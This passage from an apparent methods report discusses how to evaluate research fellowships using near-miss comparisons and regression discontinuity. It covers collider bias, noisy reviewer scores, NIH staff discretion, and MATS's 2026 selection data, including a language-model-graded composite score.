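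Wang and colleagues examined whether near misses did better only because rejection had filtered out weaker scientists. In both groups, people who left had weaker records than people who stayed. The near misses and narrow winners who stayed had similar records before the decision. As a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners until the same share remained in each group, starting with those who had the fewest hit papers and the most papers overall. This raised the winners' hit rate, but near misses still came out ahead.

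Wang and colleagues then looked for ways rejection might have improved people's work. Near misses did not turn to more novel research, find more eminent collaborators or change direction more than narrow winners did. About 40% of near misses and 42% of winners moved to another institution. Near misses had a slight tendency to publish on fashionable topics, but it did not account for the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that effort or determination, neither of which they could observe, may explain it. The case for a benefit from rejection therefore depends on ruling out selection.

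### The replication with six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested both findings in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using 109,624 applications to 14 programmes from six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. The journal eLife published the study as a reviewed preprint, with the reviewers' comments.

Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those funded later won a larger or more senior grant from the same funder, against 15% of those not funded. Near the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18% (n = 1,699, p = 0.087). The difference is about 3 points before rounding, so roughly three quarters of the 11-point gap was selection bias. The p-value is the probability, under the researchers' statistical model, that the true difference favors unfunded applicants. An ordinary two-sided test would give a value about twice as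 large. If the two groups were similar in size, a 95% interval would run from about −1 to +6 points, well below the 16 points that Bol and colleagues found.

The pooled figure averages over large differences between funders. Near the threshold in Luxembourg, 46% of funded applicants won a later award, against 14% of unfunded ones. At Canada's federal health research funder, the figures were 38% and 50%, so the rejected applicants did better. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect'*, an announcement by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the project, reports evidence of the effect across all funders. That claim is too strong, since in Austria 16% of all funded early-career applicants won a later award, against 23% of unfunded ones.

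To find out why earlier winners did better, Traag and colleagues built a model that infers each applicant's underlying quality from review scores and citations. They used it to estimate how earlier funding affects a person's chance of applying again and the later application's review scores. For someone of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a success and 29% after a rejection. This difference was robust at every funder except one, in British Columbia. Earlier funding did not raise later review scores and may have lowered them slightly, although that result changed with the model's assumptions.

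The two studies agree that rejected applicants apply less, but only Bol and colleagues found signs that reviewers favour earlier winners, possibly because Dutch reviewers could count earlier grants as evidence of merit. Traag and colleagues also had less precise data than Bol and colleagues. Most of their 14 programmes had no strict cutoff, so they estimated a threshold for each competition and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications nearest to it. If panels used their discretion to pick people with better prospects, some selection bias remains. They also could not follow applicants from one funder to another, so someone who found money elsewhere looks the same in their data as someone who gave up. Both problems would tend to exaggerate the advantage of winning.

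The setback effect seemed to replicate only among applicants near the threshold who applied again five years later. Traag and colleagues scored each paper by dividing its citations by the average for its field and year. Among those who applied again, papers published between the two applications had an average score of 6.35 for people the funder had first rejected and 3.90 for people it had funded (p = 0.019). But when they included everyone near the threshold, papers published after the first decision scored about the same in both groups.

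The result among those who applied again is also fragile. It disappeared for every funder when Traag and colleagues used a gap of ten years instead of five. In the published reviews of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one reviewer noted that the five-year result seems to come from a single funder, in Austria. Another asked to see the ten-year analysis in full. eLife lists the preprint as not yet revised.

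### How a comparison of those who carry on can mislead

Suppose a funder has 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses. Each group has 20 strong researchers and 80 ordinary ones. 30% of the strong researchers' papers become hits, compared with 10% of the ordinary researchers' papers. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, and the grant has no effect on the quality of anyone's work, so 14% of each group's papers are hits.

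Some years later, the researchers can apply for a senior grant. Half of the winners apply, with strong and ordinary researchers applying at the same rate. The other half are content with the money they have or have moved to jobs where they don't need it. Among near misses, all 20 strong researchers apply, because their work is going well and they still need money. Only 10 of the 80 ordinary ones apply, because a rejection followed by middling results has discouraged the others.

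| | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and ordinary researchers at the first decision | 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 |
| Hit rate, everyone | 14% | 14% |
| Strong and ordinary researchers who apply again | 10 and 40 | 20 and 10 |
| Hit rate, those who apply again | 14% | 23% |
| Hit rate after removing the 20 weakest winners | 17% | 23% |

Among people who applied again, near misses have a hit rate 9 points higher than winners. This is because rejection changed who applied again, not because it improved anyone's work. Two thirds of the near misses in this group are strong, compared with a fifth of the winners.

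A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. Reapplying is a collider here because it depends on both the funding decision and the applicant's strength. The decision and strength are unrelated among all 200 people, but they become related once the analyst keeps only those who applied again. Collider bias is the false effect that results. Keeping only people who stayed in the field, answered a survey or published a paper causes the same bias.

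A regression at the cutoff does not remove this bias. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are similar at the time of the decision, but selecting among them by what they did afterwards can make the two groups different again. Wang and colleagues' main estimates, including those from the fuzzy design, apply to scientists who stayed active.

The stayers in their two groups had similar records before the decision, but this does not settle the matter, because selection can also depend on what happens afterwards. Someone who writes an excellent paper two years after a rejection has a good reason to apply again, while someone whose next project fails may give up. Earlier records need not reveal this kind of selection. In the replication, near misses who applied again had a somewhat higher citation score before their first application than funded applicants who applied again (4.79 against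 4.24), but the difference was not significant.

### Why removing the weakest winners is not a cure

In the example, 50 winners and 30 near misses apply again. The analyst can equalize the groups by removing the 20 weakest winners, all of whom are ordinary. The remaining 30 winners include 10 strong researchers and 20 ordinary ones, with a hit rate of 17%. Near misses still lead by nearly 7 points, although the true effect is zero, because the other 10 strong winners did not apply again and trimming cannot add them to the sample.

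Removal does work provided that everyone who would carry on after a rejection would also have carried on after winning. If that had been true in the example, the 50 winners who applied would have included all 20 strong ones and 30 ordinary ones. Removing 20 of the ordinary ones would then have left 20 strong and 10 ordinary researchers, the same mixture as among the near misses.

That condition is more plausible for the NIH study than for the replication. Wang and colleagues counted any later NIH application as a sign of activity, and most winners who wanted to keep a laboratory would eventually have needed another grant. Traag and colleagues' comparison required an application for a particular kind of grant exactly five years later, which a successful researcher might have had no reason to submit. So selection may explain less of the lead that Wang and colleagues found. But a net difference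 of 11 or 12 percentage points in the share who stayed could result from larger movements in both directions, with some people staying only because they lost and others only because they won.

When Traag and colleagues removed the weakest winners from their own data, the near misses' lead shrank only a little, yet comparing everyone near the threshold showed no significant difference. Collider bias would produce this pattern, which is the best evidence that a lead can remain after the weakest winners are removed without being real. This evidence doesn't prove the NIH result wrong, because the funders, periods and citation measures differ.

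The Dutch success rates need the same caution because the 44% and 25% cover only people who chose to apply for the mid-career grant. If the near misses who applied were a stronger group than the winners who applied, the true penalty for an earlier rejection was larger than the gap between those rates. The overall shares who won a mid-career grant, 26% and 10%, do not have this problem because they are calculated from everyone in each group.

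### Following everyone who applied

A fellowship study should set its list of applicants on the day of the admission decision and follow all of them, including those who later leave the field. For an outcome such as working in AI safety, people who leave count as 0. For output, the analyst can count papers, or highly cited papers, per original applicant, so that someone who published nothing also counts as 0. The average quality of a person's papers is a poor main outcome because it is undefined for anyone who published none.

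The rule matters most for programmes that succeed in keeping people in a field. In the example, 40 ordinary winners carried on, compared with 10 ordinary near misses. If the grant had caused that difference, comparing only those who carried on would make the programme appear to lower the quality of research, when it had kept 30 more people in the field. A fellowship that helps its marginal fellows find a first job could look harmful in the same way. An evaluator can still describe the work of people who stayed, but should not present the difference between fellows and near misses in that group as the fellowship's effect.

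Removing rejected applicants because they later succeeded, as Ghirelli and colleagues did in their ERC study, creates the opposite error and makes a grant look too effective. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, the evaluation of British medical awards, similarly left out 45 of the 451 unsuccessful finalists because they had won an early-career award from another funder. People rejected by an AI safety fellowship may also be admitted later or join another programme, and they belong in the comparison group for the round in which they were rejected.

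Following every applicant also means looking for people who are hard to find. Traag and colleagues matched 97% of funded applicants and 95% of unfunded ones to a publication record. A fellowship that relies on a survey might hear from most of its fellows but only a third of the people it rejected. Public records such as staff pages and papers avoid that imbalance because they don't depend on people replying.

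Even with complete records, a cutoff study compares winning with being rejected, and rejection may itself do harm. Suppose that 50% of marginal applicants would have entered the field if the fellowship had never existed, that 58% enter after taking part, and that 45% enter after a rejection. A cutoff study would measure an effect of 13 points, of which 5 come from discouraging the people turned away. The 13 points are the correct difference between winning and being rejected, but the fellowship raised its fellows' rate of entry by only 8 points over what it would have been without the program.

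How much this discourages people depends partly on what a programme tells them. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that near misses do not conclude that trying again is hopeless. Canada's federal health research funder also gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it could not fund. Traag and colleagues think this may be one reason its winners show less of a later advantage. Either measure would help applicants but make a fellowship's effect at the cutoff look smaller, so an evaluator needs to record what near misses were told and offered in each round.

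## What if selection scores are noisy or the cutoff is not followed?

Experts who judge the same researcher often disagree, and programme staff do not always follow the scores. Noise in the scores improves a comparison at the cutoff, as long as the programme admitted people on those same scores. Departures from the scores, however, can bring back selection bias, depending on what staff knew about the applicants they favoured.

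### Why noise in a score helps

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applicants. The rest is noise, such as a harsh reviewer or a bad interview. Let an applicant's true quality be the average score she would get from a very large number of reviewers. Given the one score she actually got, the best estimate of her true quality is

E(true quality | score) = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

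where the mean is the average score of all applicants. The formula is exact when quality and noise both follow a bell curve, and is often a fair approximation otherwise.

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 10, with a mean of 6, a cutoff of 7 and a reliability of 0.3. A narrow winner who scored 7.1 has an expected true quality of 6.33, and a near-miss applicant who scored 6.9 has 6.27. The 0.2 gap in their scores therefore corresponds to an expected gap of only 0.06 in true quality.

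Noise in the scores also reduces the bias from using a wide band. For the invented Programme A, including everyone within 10 points of the cutoff gave a gap of 25 points, when the true effect was 15. If reviewers had measured the same quality with a reliability of 0.3, outcomes would rise only 0.3 times as steeply with the score, and the gap would be about 18.

Noise in the scores still harms the programme, which turns away some applicants who are better than those it admits. Reliable scores also don't show that reviewers can predict careers, because reviewers might agree perfectly about an applicant and all be wrong.

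These advantages apply only to the score that determined admission. Suppose a programme admits everyone with a final score of at least 7, but an analyst has only preliminary scores, which differ from the final ones by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The programme would admit about 34% of applicants with a preliminary score of 6.8 and about 66% of those with 7.2. The admission rate rises smoothly through 7, so there is no jump from which to estimate an effect. The analyst needs the score that staff used to decide admission, including any errors in it.

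### Using the noise as a lottery

An ordinary cutoff regression relies on smoothness and does not directly use noise in the selection scores. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020; final version in *Biometrika*, 2025) develops a method that relies on the noise instead.

Suppose the noise in the fellowship's scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. An applicant whose true quality is 6.8 then has a 34% chance of scoring 7 or more. The chance is 66% at a true quality of 7.2 and 2% at 6. Admission is like a lottery whose odds depend on true quality. If the analyst knew these odds, she could compare winners and losers who had the same chance of admission, as in a randomised trial.

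True quality is unobservable, so the method balances it indirectly. The analyst gives each winner a weight γ₊(z) and each loser a weight γ₋(z), both depending on the score z. Let p(z | u) be the probability that someone of true quality u gets the score z. The average weight that people of quality u contribute to the winning side is

h₊(u) = ∫ γ₊(z) p(z | u) dz, over scores at or above the cutoff

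and h₋(u) is the same calculation for scores below the cutoff. The analyst chooses weights that make h₊(u) and h₋(u) as nearly equal as possible at every u, after scaling both sets of weights to the same total. Applicants of each true quality then count about equally on the two sides, so the difference between the weighted average outcomes estimates the effect of the award. Some imbalance may remain. When the outcome is yes or no, it can bias the estimate only by a limited amount, and the method widens the confidence interval to allow for the worst case.

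The method of Eckles and colleagues lets applicants' prospects vary with their scores, but it has demanding requirements of its own. Treating a narrow band around the cutoff as a small lottery instead assumes that scores inside the band are unrelated to prospects, which Eckles and colleagues consider often unrealistic.

The analyst must know how the noise in the scores is distributed, usually from repeated measurements of the same people. Underestimating the noise makes the result less precise but still valid. Overestimating it may make the result invalid, because the analyst would be treating real differences between applicants as luck. The noise must also be unrelated to later outcomes among people of the same true quality. The basic version of the method assumes that everyone above the cutoff gets the award and nobody below it does.

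Eckles and colleagues tested the method on 11,306 South African patients diagnosed with HIV. Guidelines recommended immediate treatment for anyone whose count of CD4 immune cells was below 350, and the researchers estimated whether this kept patients in care a year later. To measure the noise, they used repeated blood tests on 553 other people, whose results varied by roughly 20% by chance alone. An ordinary cutoff regression put the effect at 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25. The method that relies on the noise put it at 11 points, with an interval from 1 to 21. The second estimate rests on weaker assumptions about the outcome, but its interval almost reaches zero even with thousands of patients.

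A fellowship could estimate its own noise if two reviewers scored each application independently. If the differences between their scores had a standard deviation of 1.4, each reviewer's noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4/√2 = 1.0, and the average of the two about 0.7. It is harder to show that the noise is unrelated to outcomes. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for a Norwegian study of grant reviewers, points out that reviewers may disagree because they bring different expertise. If one reviewer scores an applicant highly because she alone recognises an important idea, the "noise" in her score predicts success. The ordinary cutoff regression can still work in this case, because her judgement is no reason to expect outcomes to jump at exactly 7. For most fellowships, noise is therefore more useful as a reason to trust the ordinary regression than as the basis for an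 alternative to it.

### How noisy is the selection of researchers?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement between reviewers of the same application, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score.

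If the programme admitted people on uncorrected scores, correcting them for harsh reviewers would change who appears to be above the cutoff and blur the jump in admission. Differences in reviewers' harshness also help the comparison, provided that programmes assign reviewers without regard to applicants' prospects.

The experiment probably exaggerates how noisy an ordinary round is, because NIH had eventually funded every proposal in it. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that some were funded immediately and others after revision. Reliability is lower when applicants are more similar in quality, even if reviewers are equally careful. If true quality and noise each have a variance of 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In a stronger group where the variance of true quality is only 0.25, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The mean and the reliability in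 the formula above must therefore come from the same pool of applicants.

Reliability estimates from funders' own records are higher. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a trial of feedback for reviewers, cites earlier intraclass correlations for average ratings, which estimate the reliability of a proposal's average score. They were 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. At those values, a 0.2-point gap in scores implies a true gap of 0.04 to 0.11.

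Selection scores are sometimes less noisy than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of proposals to a European Union scheme, found high agreement between experts, both before and after they met to settle on a score. Evaluators should therefore measure the reliability of each fellowship's own scores.

Reviewers can also give similar scores and still disagree about who should win. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) applied a hypothetical funding line to the scores of pairs of reviewers. The pairs agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Their scores differed more for the poorer applications, but rarely fell on opposite sides of the line. Among strong candidates, a different reviewer would often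 have changed the decision.

Panel discussion can make scores look more reliable than they are. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a presentation of the same research programme, reports that agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Members of a panel had persuaded one another, and another panel would have reached different conclusions. A fellowship programme that estimates reliability from scores given after discussion would therefore get a figure that is much too high.

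There may be no simple way to remove disagreement among reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and found that most had small associations with disagreement.

Evidence from AI safety is much thinner. A researcher who writes as LawrenceC collected some in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), a post encouraging people not to give up after a rejection. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now looked most promising had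 at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A standard deviation of 1.37 in the differences between early and later ratings is large, because most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The correlation between the early and later ratings depends on their exact spread, which the researcher did not report. It would be about 0.06 if both sets had a standard deviation of 1.0, 0.35 if they had 1.2, and 0.58 if they had 1.5.

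These ratings are weak evidence about fellowship scores. The researcher guessed the early ratings in hindsight, so they may be too close to the later ones and understate the change. But some of the change was real, because people improve at different rates. A first meeting also gives less information than a work test and an interview. Still, the ratings make it plausible that small score differences between junior candidates mean little.

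### When decisions depart from the score

The comparison becomes biased when selectors use what they know about an applicant's prospects to decide whether she falls above or below the cutoff. This can happen even if they believe they are following the scores.

Panels can safely revise scores after discussion if they do so before anyone knows the cutoff and then follow the new scores. Revising scores once the cutoff is known can bias the comparison. Suppose that 10 applicants score just above the cutoff and 10 just below, and that each group has an average 50% chance of entering the field, with or without a fellowship. The panel then raises two exceptional applicants, each with a 90% chance, from below the cutoff to above it and funds two extra places for them. The 12 winners now have an average chance of 57%, compared with 40% for the eight remaining near-miss applicants, so the fellowship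 appears to have an effect of 17 percentage points when it has none.

Using the scores from before the discussion removes this bias. The two original groups of 10 have the same outcomes, and scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of admission from 20% to 100%. A fuzzy design divides the zero difference in outcomes by the 80-percentage-point increase in admission, which gives the correct estimate of no effect.

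Ties are common when reviewers use whole or half points. Suppose eight applicants score exactly 7 and three places remain. If staff draw lots, they have run a small randomised trial, which is better than a cutoff comparison. If they reread the files and choose the three they like best, comparing those three with the other five brings back selection bias. The analyst can instead keep all eight on the upper side of a cutoff at 7, where the chance of admission rises from zero to 3/8, or 38%.

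Quotas are usually easy to handle. If a fellowship reserves places for governance research, or lets each mentor choose from a separate list, each list has its own cutoff, and an analyst can treat the lists like separate panels. Quotas are harder to handle when staff change them after seeing the candidates. If staff add a tenth place because the tenth candidate looks outstanding, but would otherwise have stopped at nine, they had special reason to believe in the last winner. Fixing the number of places in advance prevents this.

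Some admission decisions depend on information that is not in the score. A programme may use scores only to choose whom to interview, then admit people based on the interview. Crossing the interview cutoff then raises the chance of admission only modestly. This is still a usable fuzzy design, though a noisy one, if the interview itself has no effect on applicants who are later rejected.

### Staff discretion at NIH

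The fullest study of departures from the cutoff is *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020), which examined 14,276 people who applied for NIH's F32 fellowship between 1996 and 2008. Ginther and Heggeness explain that NIH institutes use more discretion for fellowships than for large research grants because a mistaken award costs little money and because institute leaders want to shape the next generation of scientists.

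NIH did not record its pay lines, so Ginther and Heggeness reconstructed them from the number of awards, much as Jacob and Lefgren had, but separately for each funding round. Applicants above the line who got no fellowship were "skipped", and those below it who got one were "reached".

They then used matching to compare these groups. The outcome in the table is the chance of winning an R01 at least four years after the fellowship application.

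| Group | Score above the line? | Received the fellowship? | Chance of an R01, compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded in order | Yes | Yes | 8.6 points higher |
| Skipped | Yes | No | 8.3 points higher |
| Reached | No | Yes | 7.8 points higher |
| Not funded | No | No | |

Ginther and Heggeness compared "reached" applicants, whom staff funded despite worse scores, with "skipped" applicants, whom staff passed over despite better ones. Reached applicants were 4.7 percentage points less likely to win an R01, even though they had received the fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that reviewers' scores identify future independent scientists better than staff do, and that staff discretion leads institutes to fund weaker scientists.

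The size of that difference is uncertain. The table implies a gap of only half a point between reached and skipped applicants, while the direct comparison gives 4.7 points. The two need not agree exactly because they cover different mixtures of applicants. But such a large discrepancy shows how much the result depends on the matching.

The skipped group may also have had advantages that don't imply poor judgement by staff. One institute told applicants that it considers their other research support, so it may skip people who already have funding. Anyone who turned down a fellowship for a better post could appear in the data as skipped. Both groups would probably do well. Staff may also have had goals other than producing R01s, such as supporting a neglected disease area.

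### Their case against the cutoff method

Ginther and Heggeness argue that cutoff comparisons are not valid for awards like the F32. Of 701 combinations of year, institute and round, 37.5% funded applicants strictly in score order. These were mostly small rounds and had 10.7% of applicants. They also counted a round as suitable for a fuzzy design if staff passed over a better-scored applicant or funded a worse-scored one in fewer than 10% of cases. This raised the share to 61.5% of rounds, with 47.9% of applicants.

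Their other objection is that money can move between rounds and between programmes, so the pay line may depend on how many good applicants there are. They argue that this violates the assumptions of even a fuzzy design.

The figures are a strong argument against a sharp design, which would treat every F32 applicant above the line as a fellow. They are weaker evidence against a fuzzy design, which requires a jump in the chance of admission at the line, not that departures be rare. The 10% rule does not measure that jump, known as the first stage. Suppose a round has 100 applicants and 40 awards. If staff skip three of the 10 people just above the line and fund three of the 10 just below it, only 6% of cases depart from the order, but the first stage is 40 percentage points. If staff instead skip six of the 40 people above the line and fund six of the 60 below it, with both groups spread evenly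 over the scores, 12% of cases depart from the order, but the first stage is 75 points. The second round fails the 10% test although it would give the more precise estimate.

Discretion makes the estimate less precise when it shrinks the first stage, which is the jump in the probability of an award at the cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren found a jump of 34 percentage points for the F32. With a first stage of that size, the standard error of the estimated effect is about three times that of the jump in outcomes, which is a serious problem for a small fellowship.

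Analysing only the rounds that followed the scores can create bias. Suppose staff fund a near-miss applicant whenever they think she is exceptional, and pass over an applicant just above the cutoff whenever they have doubts about him. The rounds that followed the scores are then those in which no near-miss applicant seemed exceptional and no one just above the cutoff raised doubts. If staff judgement predicts outcomes at all, winners in those rounds will do better than losers even if the fellowship has no effect. Including every round avoids this problem.

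Budget changes matter less than Ginther and Heggeness suggest. If an institute gets more money because a round has many strong applicants, the cutoff moves for everyone, and people just above and just below the new cutoff remain comparable. The comparison fails if the institute finds money for one particular person at the margin, as in the example of the tenth place. That is most likely in small rounds, where one person can determine where the cutoff falls. Ginther and Heggeness found that staff skipped and reached about equally often in all three rounds of the year, so there is no sign that money left over from earlier rounds drove these decisions.

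Staff could also bias the estimate by how they argue for candidates. If programme officers assume that anyone above the line is safe, they may argue only for people just below it. Some applicants would then lose a place by scoring slightly higher, which a fuzzy design assumes never happens. Suppose that, out of 100 applicants at the line, crossing it makes 60 gain a place and 10 lose one, so the first stage is 50 points. If the fellowship's effect is 15 points for the 60 and 30 points for the 10, outcomes jump by 9 − 3 = 6 points, and the estimate is 6/0.5 = 12 points rather than 15. This error is modest, but it would be larger if more applicants lost places this way, or if those who did would have gained even more from the fellowship.

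Ginther and Heggeness recommend matching instead, but as in the matched F32 study described earlier, the estimate is too high if staff chose well for reasons the data do not record. Good judgement by staff does not by itself bias a fuzzy design. Ginther and Heggeness found that staff picked relatively poorly, which makes this bias less of a worry for the F32, but it remains a worry for fellowships whose staff judge applicants well.

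The fuzzy design fails when discretion makes the chance of admission fall gradually as scores get worse, with no jump at any cutoff. Some NIH institutes seem to have made awards this way. Applicants just on either side of a cutoff then have nearly the same chance of admission, and a larger sample cannot fix this. Anyone with the scores and admission decisions can check for a jump before paying to trace applicants' careers.

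## What do an AI safety fellowship's selection data look like?

Checking for a jump in admission at a cutoff requires only applicants' scores and admission decisions, and much of this information is public for one AI safety fellowship, MATS. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis dated 10 May 2026, describes how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows and compares that round with four earlier ones. Outsiders can use its tables to assess whether a cutoff comparison would work at each stage where MATS rejected applicants.

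### How far to trust the analysis

The analysis is unsigned and hosted on a general web-hosting service, not on MATS's own site, and MATS does not seem to have confirmed it publicly. Whoever wrote it had applications, mentors' evaluations and publication records for several cohorts, so it probably came from inside MATS or from someone working for it. An AI tool probably did part of the work, because the notes cite a CLAUDE.md file, where programmers put instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The 2025 alumni survey results discussed in the first section come from the same set of pages and deserve the same caution.

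MATS's own statements agree with the analysis where the two overlap. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer, roughly the same numbers as in the analysis. It tells prospective applicants that it selects 4–7% of them, and the figures in the analysis imply 5.7%. These matches make it unlikely that the analysis was made up, but they don't verify any particular table.

The tables are more reliable than the commentary. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* sorts 575 applicants who had reached mentor review into ten groups by their central score, and concludes that people in the bottom several groups "essentially never get ranked" by a mentor. But its table shows that mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of the applicants in the four lowest groups. It also proposes a minimum score around the 30th to 40th percentile, on the grounds that this would exclude nobody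 with a real chance. Mentors ranked 32 people from below the 30th percentile, about a quarter of all those they ranked.

Other pages have similar errors. According to the commentary in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree grew, but the table shows it fell from 44% to 35%. The tables can be wrong too. In *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the analyst reports fixing a software bug that had silently emptied the column recording whom mentors ranked. Two pages give different counts for the same stage of selection, 804 and 1,059 people.

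### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS first reviewed applications centrally in its Summer 2026 round. Applicants described their background and chose one or more research tracks, such as theory or policy. The empirical track, for experimental work on AI models, was by far the largest, with 1,683 applicants. A language model filtered out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then graded the rest. The strongest went on to mentor review, where they applied to individual streams, each made up of one mentor or a small group of mentors with a shared research agenda.

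Each stream read its applications, usually invited some people to an interview or work test, and submitted a ranked list of those it would take. The counts below come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream took an interest (for example, with an interview or work test) | 519 | 23.6% |
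| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Waitlist | 63 | 2.9% |

MATS could therefore draw a cutoff in several places. The first screen is the least useful, since applicants who barely passed it had almost no chance of a place. The bar between the 189 ranked applicants and the 330 whom streams considered but did not rank mattered far more for admission, but there was no common score there. Each mentor decided after reading applications and often after talking to people, so comparing applicants across that bar would bring back selection bias. The remaining options are the gate before mentor review and the line between an offer and the waitlist.

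### The composite score

On the empirical track, a single number decided who passed the gate. A language model graded each applicant's materials against written rubrics for research skills (RS), machine-learning engineering (MLE), software engineering (SWE), mathematics and soft skills (SS). A formula then combined the grades into a composite score from 0 to 4:

TE = 0.50 × MLE + 0.30 × SWE + 0.20 × Math
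composite = 0.50 × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS

TE stands for technical execution. Before the research grade enters the formula, it is multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams she is interested in, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

An applicant with grades of 3 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills has a TE of 2.3. Her composite is 1.50 + 0.81 + 0.45 = 2.76 if her experience is directly relevant and 2.16 if it is distant, so her choice of streams alone can change her score by 0.6 points. The average composite was 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached mentor review and 1.78 among those who did not.

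The formula's weights were originally set by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* refits them to best predict which applicants mentors would rank. It measures success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Refitting raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, but the intervals overlapped heavily, so the original weights were about as good as the refitted ones.

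An AUC of 0.67 means that the composite only loosely matched mentors' judgments of who was good. It was even worse at predicting results on a take-home test set by one large group of mentors. Among the 87 people who took the test, the correlation was 0.05 (interval −0.17 to 0.26). Those 87 had already passed the screen, which makes a low correlation more likely.

### The gate before mentor review

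Applicants who cleared the gate were only considered by a mentor, not admitted, so the gate is less suited to a regression discontinuity than it seems. It does have some features that suit the design, since everyone on the track had a numerical score, the model assigned it before any mentor had given an opinion, and nobody could know in advance exactly where the cutoff would be. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the results by fifths of the composite score, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

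| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentor review | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Many people with low scores still reached mentor review, so the gate was fuzzy. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 133 people reached review because the language model had recommended them to a particular stream, and mentors ranked 22 of them. Another 14 reached review because their coding-test scores were in the top tenth, and mentors ranked five. The 133 had an average composite of 2.22, compared with 1.78 for those who did not reach review. Many of them were probably close to the gate, where letting people through by another route reduces the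 first stage most.

On the same page, the analyst compared the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who passed the gate in the ordinary way with the 892 who did not pass it. Mentors ranked nobody in either group, which suggests that passing the gate did not improve an applicant's chance of a place. This evidence is weaker than it appears. Only 11 of the 892 were invited by a stream, so the rest could hardly have been ranked. The other group had only 14 people, so the true share ranked could be as high as 23%.

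The 14 were not near the cutoff either. Their average composite was 0.06, while the people who stayed out averaged 1.78. Most likely, the system counted missing grades as zero and these applicants came in through another track. All 2,203 applicants have a composite, including the 520 who never chose the empirical track, yet only 480 of the 791 empirical applicants in mentor review had all five grades. The analyst also gives the cutoff as 0.00, the bottom of the scale, which cannot be right. To find the true cutoff, an evaluator would need the individual scores and a record of each person's route.

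The table by fifths allows a rough guess at the first stage. If the cutoff fell near the boundary between the third and fourth fifths, and people just above it did as well in review as the average for the fourth fifth, about 14% of them would have made a mentor's list. The share was 3% in the third fifth, counting everyone whether or not they reached review, so the jump in being ranked would be about 11 percentage points. On the empirical track, 107 of the 147 ranked applicants got offers, so the jump in offers would be about 8 points.

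A first stage of 8 percentage points is too small to be much use, because it makes the standard error of the fellowship's estimated effect about 12 times that of the jump in outcomes. A cutoff study at the gate could still measure the effect of mentor review on applicants, but few funders would pay to learn that.

### The line between an offer and the waitlist

Moving from the waitlist to an offer raises an applicant's chance of joining much more. At least one mentor had judged each of the 189 people in these two groups good enough. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 of the 126 people with offers accepted (86%). MATS had announced 120 fellows, so up to about 12 places may have gone to people on the waitlist. If all 12 did, 19% of the 63 people on the waitlist got in, and the average first stage was 67 percentage points.

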